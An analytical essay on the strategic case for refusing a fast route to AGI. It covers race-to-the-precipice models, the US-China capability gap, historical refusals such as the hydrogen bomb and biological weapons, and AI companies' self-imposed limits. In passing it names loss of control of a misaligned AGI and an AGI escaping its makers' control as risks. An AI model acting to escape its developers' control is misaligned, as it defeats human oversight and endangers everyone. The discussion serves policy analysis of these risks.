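The case for waiting assumes that no rival takes the fast route in the meantime. Suppose a developer can build AGI first by the fast route, at a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it refuses, a less careful rival takes the fast route with probability *q*, at a 25% risk, and otherwise everyone takes the slower route at 5%. The risk after refusing is

25*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 20*q* percent,

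which is less than 20% whenever *q* is below 75%. If the rival is as likely as not to go ahead, refusing lowers the risk to 15%. If the rival is certain to go ahead, refusing raises it to 25%.

The threshold falls quickly as the rival becomes more careless:

| Rival's risk on the fast route | Refusing is safer if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 30% | 60% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% |

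But developers are poor judges of how dangerous their rivals are. If two companies each put their own risk at 20% and the other's at 50%, each will want to build first if it thinks the other would otherwise be more than 40% likely to do so. Their estimates contradict each other, so at least one company is wrong.

With several rivals, *q* is the chance that at least one of them takes the fast route. If five rivals each independently have a 25% chance of taking it, *q* is 76%, just over the threshold. Real rivals face the same evidence and often the same laws, so their decisions are correlated and *q* would probably be lower.

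Building first can also speed up a rival. Suppose there is a chance *h* that the rival, having seen that the method works, soon launches its own system anyway, with a 25% risk. Building first then carries a risk of 20 + 20*h* percent, and the threshold for *q* rises to 75% plus *h*. If *h* is 10%, refusing is safer as long as *q* is below 85%. If *h* is more than 25%, refusing is safer even when the rival is certain to go ahead.

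The effect of refusing depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead afterward. That probability, *q*, may be lower than it looks while everyone is racing, but it may be higher if the developer has already shown that the method works. If a public demonstration raised *q* from 40% to 80%, the risk after refusing would rise from 13% to 21%, and refusing would no longer be the safer choice. A developer that might refuse a method therefore has a reason to decide before it publishes impressive results.

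### How a race makes everyone less careful

The calculation treats each developer's risk as fixed, but competition can raise it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple model to work out by how much. It has four parts:

- Each team has a level of capability, which the model picks at random between zero and a maximum, *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster.
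- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Precautions therefore cost it some chance of winning.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, if *µ* and *e* both equal 1 and neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, both settle at a safety level of 50%. A team that cut its safety by one more percentage point would be one point more likely to win, and since winning is worth 0.5 on average, this would raise its expected payoff by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the extra point of risk in those cases lowers its expected payoff by 0.005,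 which cancels the gain.

With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so an extra percentage point of risk lowers its expected payoff by only 0.002. The teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 20%, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. If enmity between the teams (*e*) falls to 0.5, the risk drops to 60% with five teams and to zero with two.

Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous in this example. If the two hostile teams can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The weaker team would give up every precaution to win, so the stronger one can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. That lead averages a third of the capability scale, which leaves an average safety level of one-third. With five teams, the two strongest are usually closer together, and the chance of disaster is 83%.

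Adding teams doesn't always make disaster more likely. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams avoid, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. When capability matters much more than risk-taking (*µ* = 6, *e* = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

If one team leaves a hostile race of five, the risk falls from 80% to 75% under the formulas for teams that know nothing about capability. If one team leaves a race of two, the race ends, because the remaining team has no competitor and no reason to skimp on safety. A refusal therefore achieves more when there are few developers. However, the model leaves out the main worry about refusing, that the team that leaves may be the most careful one.

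The model's finding about information covers only knowledge of capability, so it doesn't necessarily count against letting outsiders inspect AI companies. Inspectors could tell rivals whether a company is taking precautions without revealing how close it is to AGI. Armstrong and colleagues also accept that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. They suggest reducing enmity, merging teams, and steering research toward methods where skipping precautions gains little.

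### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

The finance researcher David Tan disputes the intuition that everyone will hold back if the possible disaster is bad enough. His December 2025 paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares a developer that deploys AGI first with one that lets a rival do so.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to anyone else. Deploying it costs 10, it has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe.

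| | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of AGI | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0 |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 |
| Cost of deploying | 10 | 0 |
| Total | −130 | −200 |

Both outcomes are terrible, but deploying first is better by 70. If the loss from the catastrophe were 10,000, the totals would be −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying first would still be better by 70. The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same in both columns, so it doesn't affect the comparison, however large it is.

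In general, if *V* is the value of AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe and *I* the cost of deploying it, going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, which in the example means any *V* above 12.5. But once the danger is counted, deploying is worthwhile in itself only if *V* is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region" because rational developers in it will deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Doubling the harm from the catastrophe raises the upper limit to 512.5 but doesn't change the lower one, so the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

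Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive if its enemy doesn't launch either, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason both sides have to hold back. In Tan's race, holding back protects nobody because the rival deploys anyway.

The result depends most on that assumption. Suppose that if the developer waits, the rival deploys with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody does. The advantage of going first is then 70 − 200(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 65%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, *q* has to be above 96.5%. When the rival might hold back, a greater danger makes developers more cautious, as most people would expect. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

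Tan also assumes that both developers would run the same risk. If one instead believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 120. The extra 50 is what Tan calls the "saviour premium," the value the developer puts on saving everyone from its rival's system. This premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear AGI most may be in the greatest hurry to build it if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

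Tan also compares leading and following on a single date, when the chance of safety is the same for both, even though he assumes that safety research makes AGI safer over time. He doesn't calculate what the two developers would gain if both waited a year.

### What would bring restraint back

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One would require a developer to hand over a deposit before deploying AGI, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so the penalty has to come before any harm. He calculates that the deposit should be twice each side's loss from a catastrophe, or 2,000 in the example, because the developer ignores its rival's loss and discounts its own. He concedes that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe but thinks smaller deposits would still help. His formula assumes the developer loses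 the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If a developer always lost it for deploying without a certificate, 400 would be enough.

Another remedy is to share the prize. If the loser received half the value of AGI, neither side would have any reason to hurry. In the example, a share of about 49% would be enough to make developers wait as long as they should. But Tan also assumes that the winner gains complete dominance, so nobody could then force it to share. Each developer would have to trust its rival's promise to do so.

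Inspections would help early in a race, because a developer that knows its rival is years away has time to be careful. Near the end they might increase the danger, because a developer that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose. Tan therefore wants governments to combine inspections with prize-sharing.

Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led to changes like these. The attack on Hugging Face is a partial test of that prediction. Within two months it had helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and rival chief executives backed him. But the accord that companies signed in September was voluntary and left their incentives largely unchanged, which is closer to what Tan expected.

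Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the risk of a shared catastrophe can deter two competing states from racing to build superintelligence. In their model, a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while one that pauses to make its system as safe as possible never does. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If its rival races, that threshold rises to about 8.9 times.

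This differs from Tan's result because a state that pauses can still win. Against an equally capable racer, it wins about 18% of the time, and each of those wins avoids the danger. If pausing meant giving up all chance of winning, a state with a racing rival would face the same risk of catastrophe whether it paused or raced, so the risk would not affect its choice, as in Tan's result. The danger therefore deters a developer from racing only if holding back makes catastrophe less likely, either because the rival may hold back too or because a safer system may still arrive first.

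A lead can also give the stronger state good reason to pause while its rival still has good reason to race. Suppose the stronger state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. By the same formulas, it should pause even against a racing rival if a catastrophe would be at least 1.4 times as bad as winning would be good. The weaker state should keep racing against a paused leader until that ratio reaches about 3.6.

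### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a country's own interests. They define racing as letting the goal of getting AGI first drive most of what a country does about advanced AI. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to race whatever the other does, and then revise the payoffs in three steps. Each number is what one side gets:

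| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the payoff when both race because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They list loss of control of a misaligned AGI, misuse of AGI by whoever controls it, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would directly address only the loss of control. The other risks also require laws, agreements and public debate, which take time and some openness.

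A race also weakens safety research, because researchers have less time to learn from each model before the next one replaces it. Much of their work involves testing whether a system is becoming dangerous, and those tests have little value if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

Racing alone has less benefit because the first country to build AGI may not dominate the others. A rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself. It could also steal the leading model, or copy it by training its own system on the model's answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, and that only the highest level stops a determined state.

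The two philosophers ask readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, and that order shows that their result depends mostly on their last step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5. Before that step, in the third version, holding back is never better than racing. Its payoff is the same if the rival holds back and lower if the rival races. After the step, holding back becomes worthwhile, but only for a country that thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same, which with these numbers means a chance of more than one in three.

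Even in the final version, a country facing a racing rival gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic, because one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race, while racing can persuade the other that it has no choice but to race. They add that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, racing might be wrong even against a racing rival, but only if racing made extinction more likely.

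The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), the political scientist Matthew Rendall and the same two philosophers still judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That is a reason to put *q* below certainty, but a Chinese company could take the fast route for commercial reasons even if its government had not decided to race.

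Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider stopping a rival by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that countries deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage such projects with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centers. This could delay superintelligence, but not permanently. As chips and methods improve, developers will eventually be able to make the same progress without huge data centers, which are the easiest targets.

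Deterrence could also lead to war. If countries protect their projects well enough against hackers and spies, the only remaining threat will be missiles, and a government might fire them at a data center because of a false report. Deterrence also works only if each side believes that the other will act. The philosophers are undecided about deterrence and prefer agreements backed by inspections and sanctions. Neither option is available to a single company, which can only refuse, argue publicly and hope that governments act.

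### How long a refusal could last

A company's refusal delays the fast route only until the next developer reaches the same point. The leading American companies are so close that one release can change their order. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Google DeepMind went from about seven months behind the leading trend to slightly ahead of it during May 2024. OpenAI's position that year ranged from nearly six months behind to a month and a half ahead. A lead of a few months is much shorter than the eight extra years the slower route takes in the running example.

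If all the American companies refused together, the nearest rivals would be Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said Kimi K3 had "reset the AI race overnight" when Moonshot released it in July.

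Later evidence suggests that the headline was exaggerated. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying.

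The gap between the US and China looks smaller when reports give it as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. A few percent can still represent months of work. In the first part of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 8 points behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. That is roughly 5% of a leading model's score, but the open models took four months to catch up.

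The estimated gap in months also depends on how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 points out that companies release models at intervals, so a new Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability. If it is better than an American model from eight months ago but worse than one from four months ago, the gap could be given as either four or eight months. He prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and compare the lines.

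A seven-month lead is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a country seven months behind has models that can handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

If the American companies stopped and Chinese developers kept up their present speed, the Chinese developers would reach the point where the Americans had stopped in about seven months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If Chinese developers could move only half as fast without new American models to copy, they would need about 14 months. The same dependence means that when American companies push ahead, they also speed up the rivals they cite as their reason for hurrying.

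The committee may have overstated this dependence. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who said this was not the only reason the gap had narrowed. Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of less computing power, and such methods would keep working if American companies stopped.

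Even a short refusal could be worthwhile if the developer used its lead for safety work and built AGI only when a rival was about to. If that work removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, seven months of it would lower a 20% risk only to 18.8%. If it removed 50% a year, the risk would fall to 13.3%. A single company could wait only as long as its lead over the nearest rival in any country, and it would have to know how long that lead was. If it planned on seven months but had only four, the rival would build AGI first.

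## Have workable technologies been refused before?

A company acting alone can refuse the fast route only while its lead lasts, but governments and scientific fields have sometimes held back a dangerous technology for longer. The United States debated giving up the hydrogen bomb and then built it. Molecular biologists paused some genetic experiments for several months, then resumed them under rules. The United States gave up biological weapons, while the Soviet Union signed a ban on them and secretly broke it. Biologists are now trying to rule out making mirror-image bacteria before anyone can do it.

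### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, about three years earlier than the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had assumed. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence responded by campaigning for the "Super," or hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American program, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington that October under Robert Oppenheimer, and none supported the effort.

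The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, although only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once scientists could ignite the fuel, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. The committee expected that a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs.

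Six members, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it might become a weapon of genocide. They also argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The six hoped that American restraint would set an example, and wrote that humanity "would be far better off not to have a demonstration of the feasibility" of the weapon until world opinion changed.

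The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." But they wanted to link American restraint to a pledge by other countries. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test its bomb and others would probably detect the test. The United States had discovered the Soviet atomic bomb this way, when one of its aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific.

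In the same report, the eight asked for more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield, so they were not refusing nuclear weapons in general. One of them, the physicist Lee DuBridge, later calculated that the Super would add little. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area, because the area grows with the energy raised to the power of two-thirds. DuBridge thought 30 atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target. One Super would take the material and reactor time needed for about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that it would be only two to three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed.

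Senator Brien McMahon, who led the congressional committee on atomic energy, used a similar comparison against the advisers. He saw no moral line between one Super and the 143 atomic bombs that could burn the same 1,000 square miles. DuBridge replied that if the country's moral position was already bad, it should make it better rather than worse. McMahon had found a weakness in the advisers' position, since they objected to mass killing with the Super while relying on atomic bombs to threaten it. *In Any Light* (1989), by the historians Galison and Bernstein, adds that Fermi and Rabi never explained why the United States would need the Super if the Soviets built one, given that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation.

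### Truman's decision

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum to President Truman (1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*), its chairman, David Lilienthal, reported that all five commissioners agreed that the bomb had no apparent peaceful use, that the Soviets could probably develop it about as quickly as the Americans, and that the United States would be able to detect their first test. Henry Smyth, who voted against the bomb, pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean, who voted for it, feared that a public renunciation would hand the Soviet Union a monopoly. He wanted to approach Moscow in secret first and to build the bomb if talks failed.

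The heads of the armed forces told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. Secretary of State Dean Acheson could not see how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Truman approved the project at a seven-minute meeting on January 31, 1950. He said in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman (1950) ordered the commission to find out whether the bomb was technically feasible.

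Six weeks later Truman secretly approved preparations for mass production without waiting to learn whether a hydrogen bomb could be built. By then the government had learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy. The United States therefore committed to the hydrogen bomb without a working design, because the Soviets might get one first.

### A "technically sweet" design

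The technical prospects then got worse. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* concluded that it was still impossible to say whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible or made economic sense. Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that the fusion reaction would probably die out. Dean told Congress that the country might have to give up 100 to 150 atomic bombs to get one hydrogen bomb, because the design needed so much tritium, a form of hydrogen that is very hard to make.

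In March 1951 Teller and Ulam found a way around these problems. Earlier designs used an atomic bomb to heat the fuel to an extreme temperature. In theirs, X-rays from the bomb would first compress the fuel to a very high density. The United States tested a device the size of a house in November 1952. In March 1954 it exploded a version that an aircraft could carry, with more than a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

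Much of the scientists' opposition faded once they had a promising design. The physicist Hans Bethe refused to join the hydrogen bomb project in February 1950, calling it morally wrong and unwise. According to Bethe's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he began some work that summer, mainly hoping to prove the bomb impossible, which he thought would give the United States the best possible security. After the new design appeared, he believed the country should have the bomb first and as soon as possible.

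Oppenheimer testified at the same hearing, in 1954, that when you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," and argue about its use afterward. He said this had been true of the atomic bomb. Hardly any of its makers had opposed building it before Germany was defeated, though the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in 1944. Oppenheimer could not imagine that his committee's 1949 report would have had the same tone if its members had known then what they knew by early 1951.

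These remarks suggest that the moral objection had rested on doubts about whether the bomb would work, but other evidence suggests that it had not. The committee had put the chance of success above one-half. In late 1945, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had opposed the Super on moral grounds while conceding that it was probably feasible. In 1952, more than a year after the new design, Oppenheimer served on a government panel that tried to prevent the first test and reach an agreement with the Soviets. Bethe had also said, before the Korean War began in June 1950, that a war might change his mind.

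The moral objection was probably sincere, but for several of these scientists it depended on what they expected the Soviets to do. Bethe had always left open working on the bomb if the Soviets might get it first. While the design looked hopeless, he could oppose the bomb and still hope that nobody would have it. A good design removed that hope, though the weapon would be just as destructive. The majority's position was harder to reconcile with helping to build the bomb. Oppenheimer had signed a statement that it "should never be produced," and Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he admitted under questioning that the statement opposed the program itself, not just a crash effort.

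In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a true hydrogen bomb, three years after the first American test. Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The United States had turned out to be well ahead, and it had powerful substitutes, including an ordinary atomic bomb, tested in November 1952, that was forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It could probably have waited for signs of a Soviet test without much danger.

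It is much more doubtful that waiting would have prevented the Soviet bomb. An essay in The New York Review of Books finds no evidence that Soviet scientists or leaders hesitated. Fermi and Rabi's proposal would have tested Soviet intentions at little disadvantage to the United States, which could have resumed work if Moscow refused. Another essay in the same magazine describes the proposal as close to a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, and says that both the bomb's supporters and its firmest opponents ignored the idea.

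### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes that caused cancer or made it resistant to antibiotics, and then escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including pioneers of the method, published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses.

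The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, scientists would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear. By 1982 patients could use human insulin made by bacteria.

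Berg and his colleagues asked for much less than a permanent refusal. The delay was short, relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of them depended on the same government funding. Scientists could reach the same goals with safer versions of the same methods. The case is a good precedent for pacing AI, which would likewise let work continue under precautions. It is much weaker evidence about whether researchers would give up a method that never became safe. The organizers at Asilomar also left biological weapons off the agenda, and by then the Soviet Union was secretly starting to use genetic engineering to develop them.

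### Biological weapons

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, and in the 1960s it tested how well they would work over large areas of the Pacific. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969 and limited further research to defense. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also much cheaper than nuclear ones, so the United States had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from copying its program.

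The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own program, hiding much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials could not prove otherwise. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

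The American decision lasted even though the Soviet Union, the main rival, was cheating, because the United States had given up a weapon it did not need. But American restraint did little to reassure the Soviets, some of whom believed the Americans were cheating too. Laboratories and fermenters for making vaccines can also produce weapons, so neither side could easily tell from outside what the other was doing.

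### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack it either, and it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

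In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. They wrote that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling new evidence that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should not support attempts to make them. One of the scientists, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the work. The group thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

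Scientists lose little by giving up mirror bacteria because they can make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, chemically. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step toward a living mirror cell. Researchers debated where to stop at meetings in 2025, and they still have to decide. In 2026 the restraint was still voluntary, and no treaty required it. It has not yet been tested the way opposition to the hydrogen bomb was in 1951, when a doubtful project suddenly looked practical.

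### When refusals last

A refusal should be easier to keep if the danger is clear, the incentives to go ahead are weak, few parties are able to do so, others can see violations, and people can get most of the benefits another way. The cases meet these conditions to different degrees:

| | Hydrogen bomb | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Mirror life | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear danger | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Strong theoretical case | Disputed |
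| Weak incentives | No | No, but waiting cost little | For the US, not the Soviet Union | Yes | No |
| Few able parties | Yes | Fairly few at first | No | Nobody yet | Yes, at the frontier |
| Visible violations | Tests, but not design work | Partly | No | Partly | Large data centers, but not their use |
| Available substitutes | Atomic bombs | Safer experiments | Nuclear weapons | Mirror molecules | For some benefits |

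The hydrogen bomb met most of these conditions, and the United States built it anyway. Its danger was obvious, only a few countries could hope to build it soon, they could not test it unnoticed, and atomic bombs could serve most of the same military purposes. Fear of a Soviet monopoly outweighed these considerations. The United States gave up biological weapons because it had little use for them, even though many countries could make them and there was no good way to catch cheats. Incentives therefore seem to matter most, and visibility seems to matter most when a rival still wants the technology. But four cases are too few to rank the conditions with confidence, and the conditions also affect one another, since a good substitute, for example, weakens the incentive to go ahead.

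These cases are also a selected sample. People remember technologies that caused a public fight, while a laboratory that quietly drops a dangerous idea may leave no record. Suppose people refused 20 dangerous technologies and built 20 others, but historians know about only one of the refusals and ten of the technologies that were built. The known record would suggest that people refuse one in 11, when they actually refused half. Secret violations cause the opposite error. In 1985, for example, the ban on biological weapons would have looked far more successful than it was. Well-known cases can help explain how refusals work or fail, but they can't show how often refusals succeed.

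By these conditions, AGI most resembles the hydrogen bomb. Companies expect enormous profits from it, governments fear that a rival will get it first, and narrower tools could provide only some of its benefits. Few companies are at the frontier, but others are only months behind. Violations would probably be harder to detect than a nuclear test, since a company can use one model to build the next without anyone outside noticing.

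AGI also differs from the hydrogen bomb in a way that could make refusal easier. A country can own hydrogen bombs for decades without using them, so building them can look safer than letting a rival have them alone. Building AGI could itself cause a catastrophe if the AGI escaped its makers' control. A government convinced of this would have a selfish reason to want nobody to build AGI, including itself. But the danger of AGI is less clear than that of the hydrogen bomb was, and governments that doubt it will mainly see the advantage of being first.

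Fermi and Rabi's proposal is probably the most useful precedent for an agreement between rivals who distrust each other. They wanted to ban a whole kind of weapon, but relied on banning tests, the one step a cheat could not hide. For AGI, the nearest equivalent would be a limit on training runs that need very large data centers. That limit would stop working if developers found a way to build AGI with much less computing power, just as a test ban would have failed if a country could have trusted an untested bomb.

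## Have AI companies kept to limits they set themselves?

AI companies have been setting limits on their own work since at least 2018. A company can decline to release a system it has built, decline to train one, or give up a method of building them. Only the last two reject a route to AGI, because a company that withholds a finished system can still use it to build the next one.

### Holding back a finished model

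In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It withheld the full version because people might use it to produce spam or fake news. It published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. By then two researchers at Brown University had built their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, so it gave up little by waiting nine months.

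Anthropic had more to lose in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. In June, after defenders had had about two months to do this, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

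Outsiders could not be sure why Anthropic had waited. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* lists two other possible reasons. The company may have lacked the computing power to serve such a large model widely, and it may have feared that competitors would train their own systems on the model's answers. Either could be true alongside the official reason. But if the delay also served Anthropic's commercial interests, it is poor evidence that the company would accept a delay that did not serve them.

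Anthropic also restricted the use of Fable 5 for AI research. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, it had limited this use without telling customers, and ended the secrecy after developers accused it of "secret sabotage." It kept the limits, and told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Its stated reasons were that its terms forbid customers to build competing AI and that it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up.

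Anthropic was therefore restricting other people's use of its best model for frontier AI research while still using it that way itself. Willison (2026) posted a proposal for the opposite arrangement, in which the company with the top-ranked model would be barred from using it for frontier research but everyone else could. A rival could still use the model to build a better one, so the proposal is wrong to claim that the frontier would stand still "by definition", but the leader would at least be restraining itself.

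In November Anthropic again held back finished models, pausing general releases of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had found its misuse filters inadequate for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring. Limits on internal use come closer than paused releases to restricting the faster route to AGI, because AI research speeds up when a company's staff use its newest model.

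### Anthropic's promise to pause training

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards needed at each level of AI capability. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had in place.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, so it kept its promise to apply a stricter level of safeguards, which it had never used before. About a week earlier, however, it had made that promise easier to keep by narrowing the level's security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by certain insiders with access to its systems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticized the change at the time.

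In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. According to Semafor, the old rule required the company to stop training a model once it reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be certain it would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses, and one board member wrote that it avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast." An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

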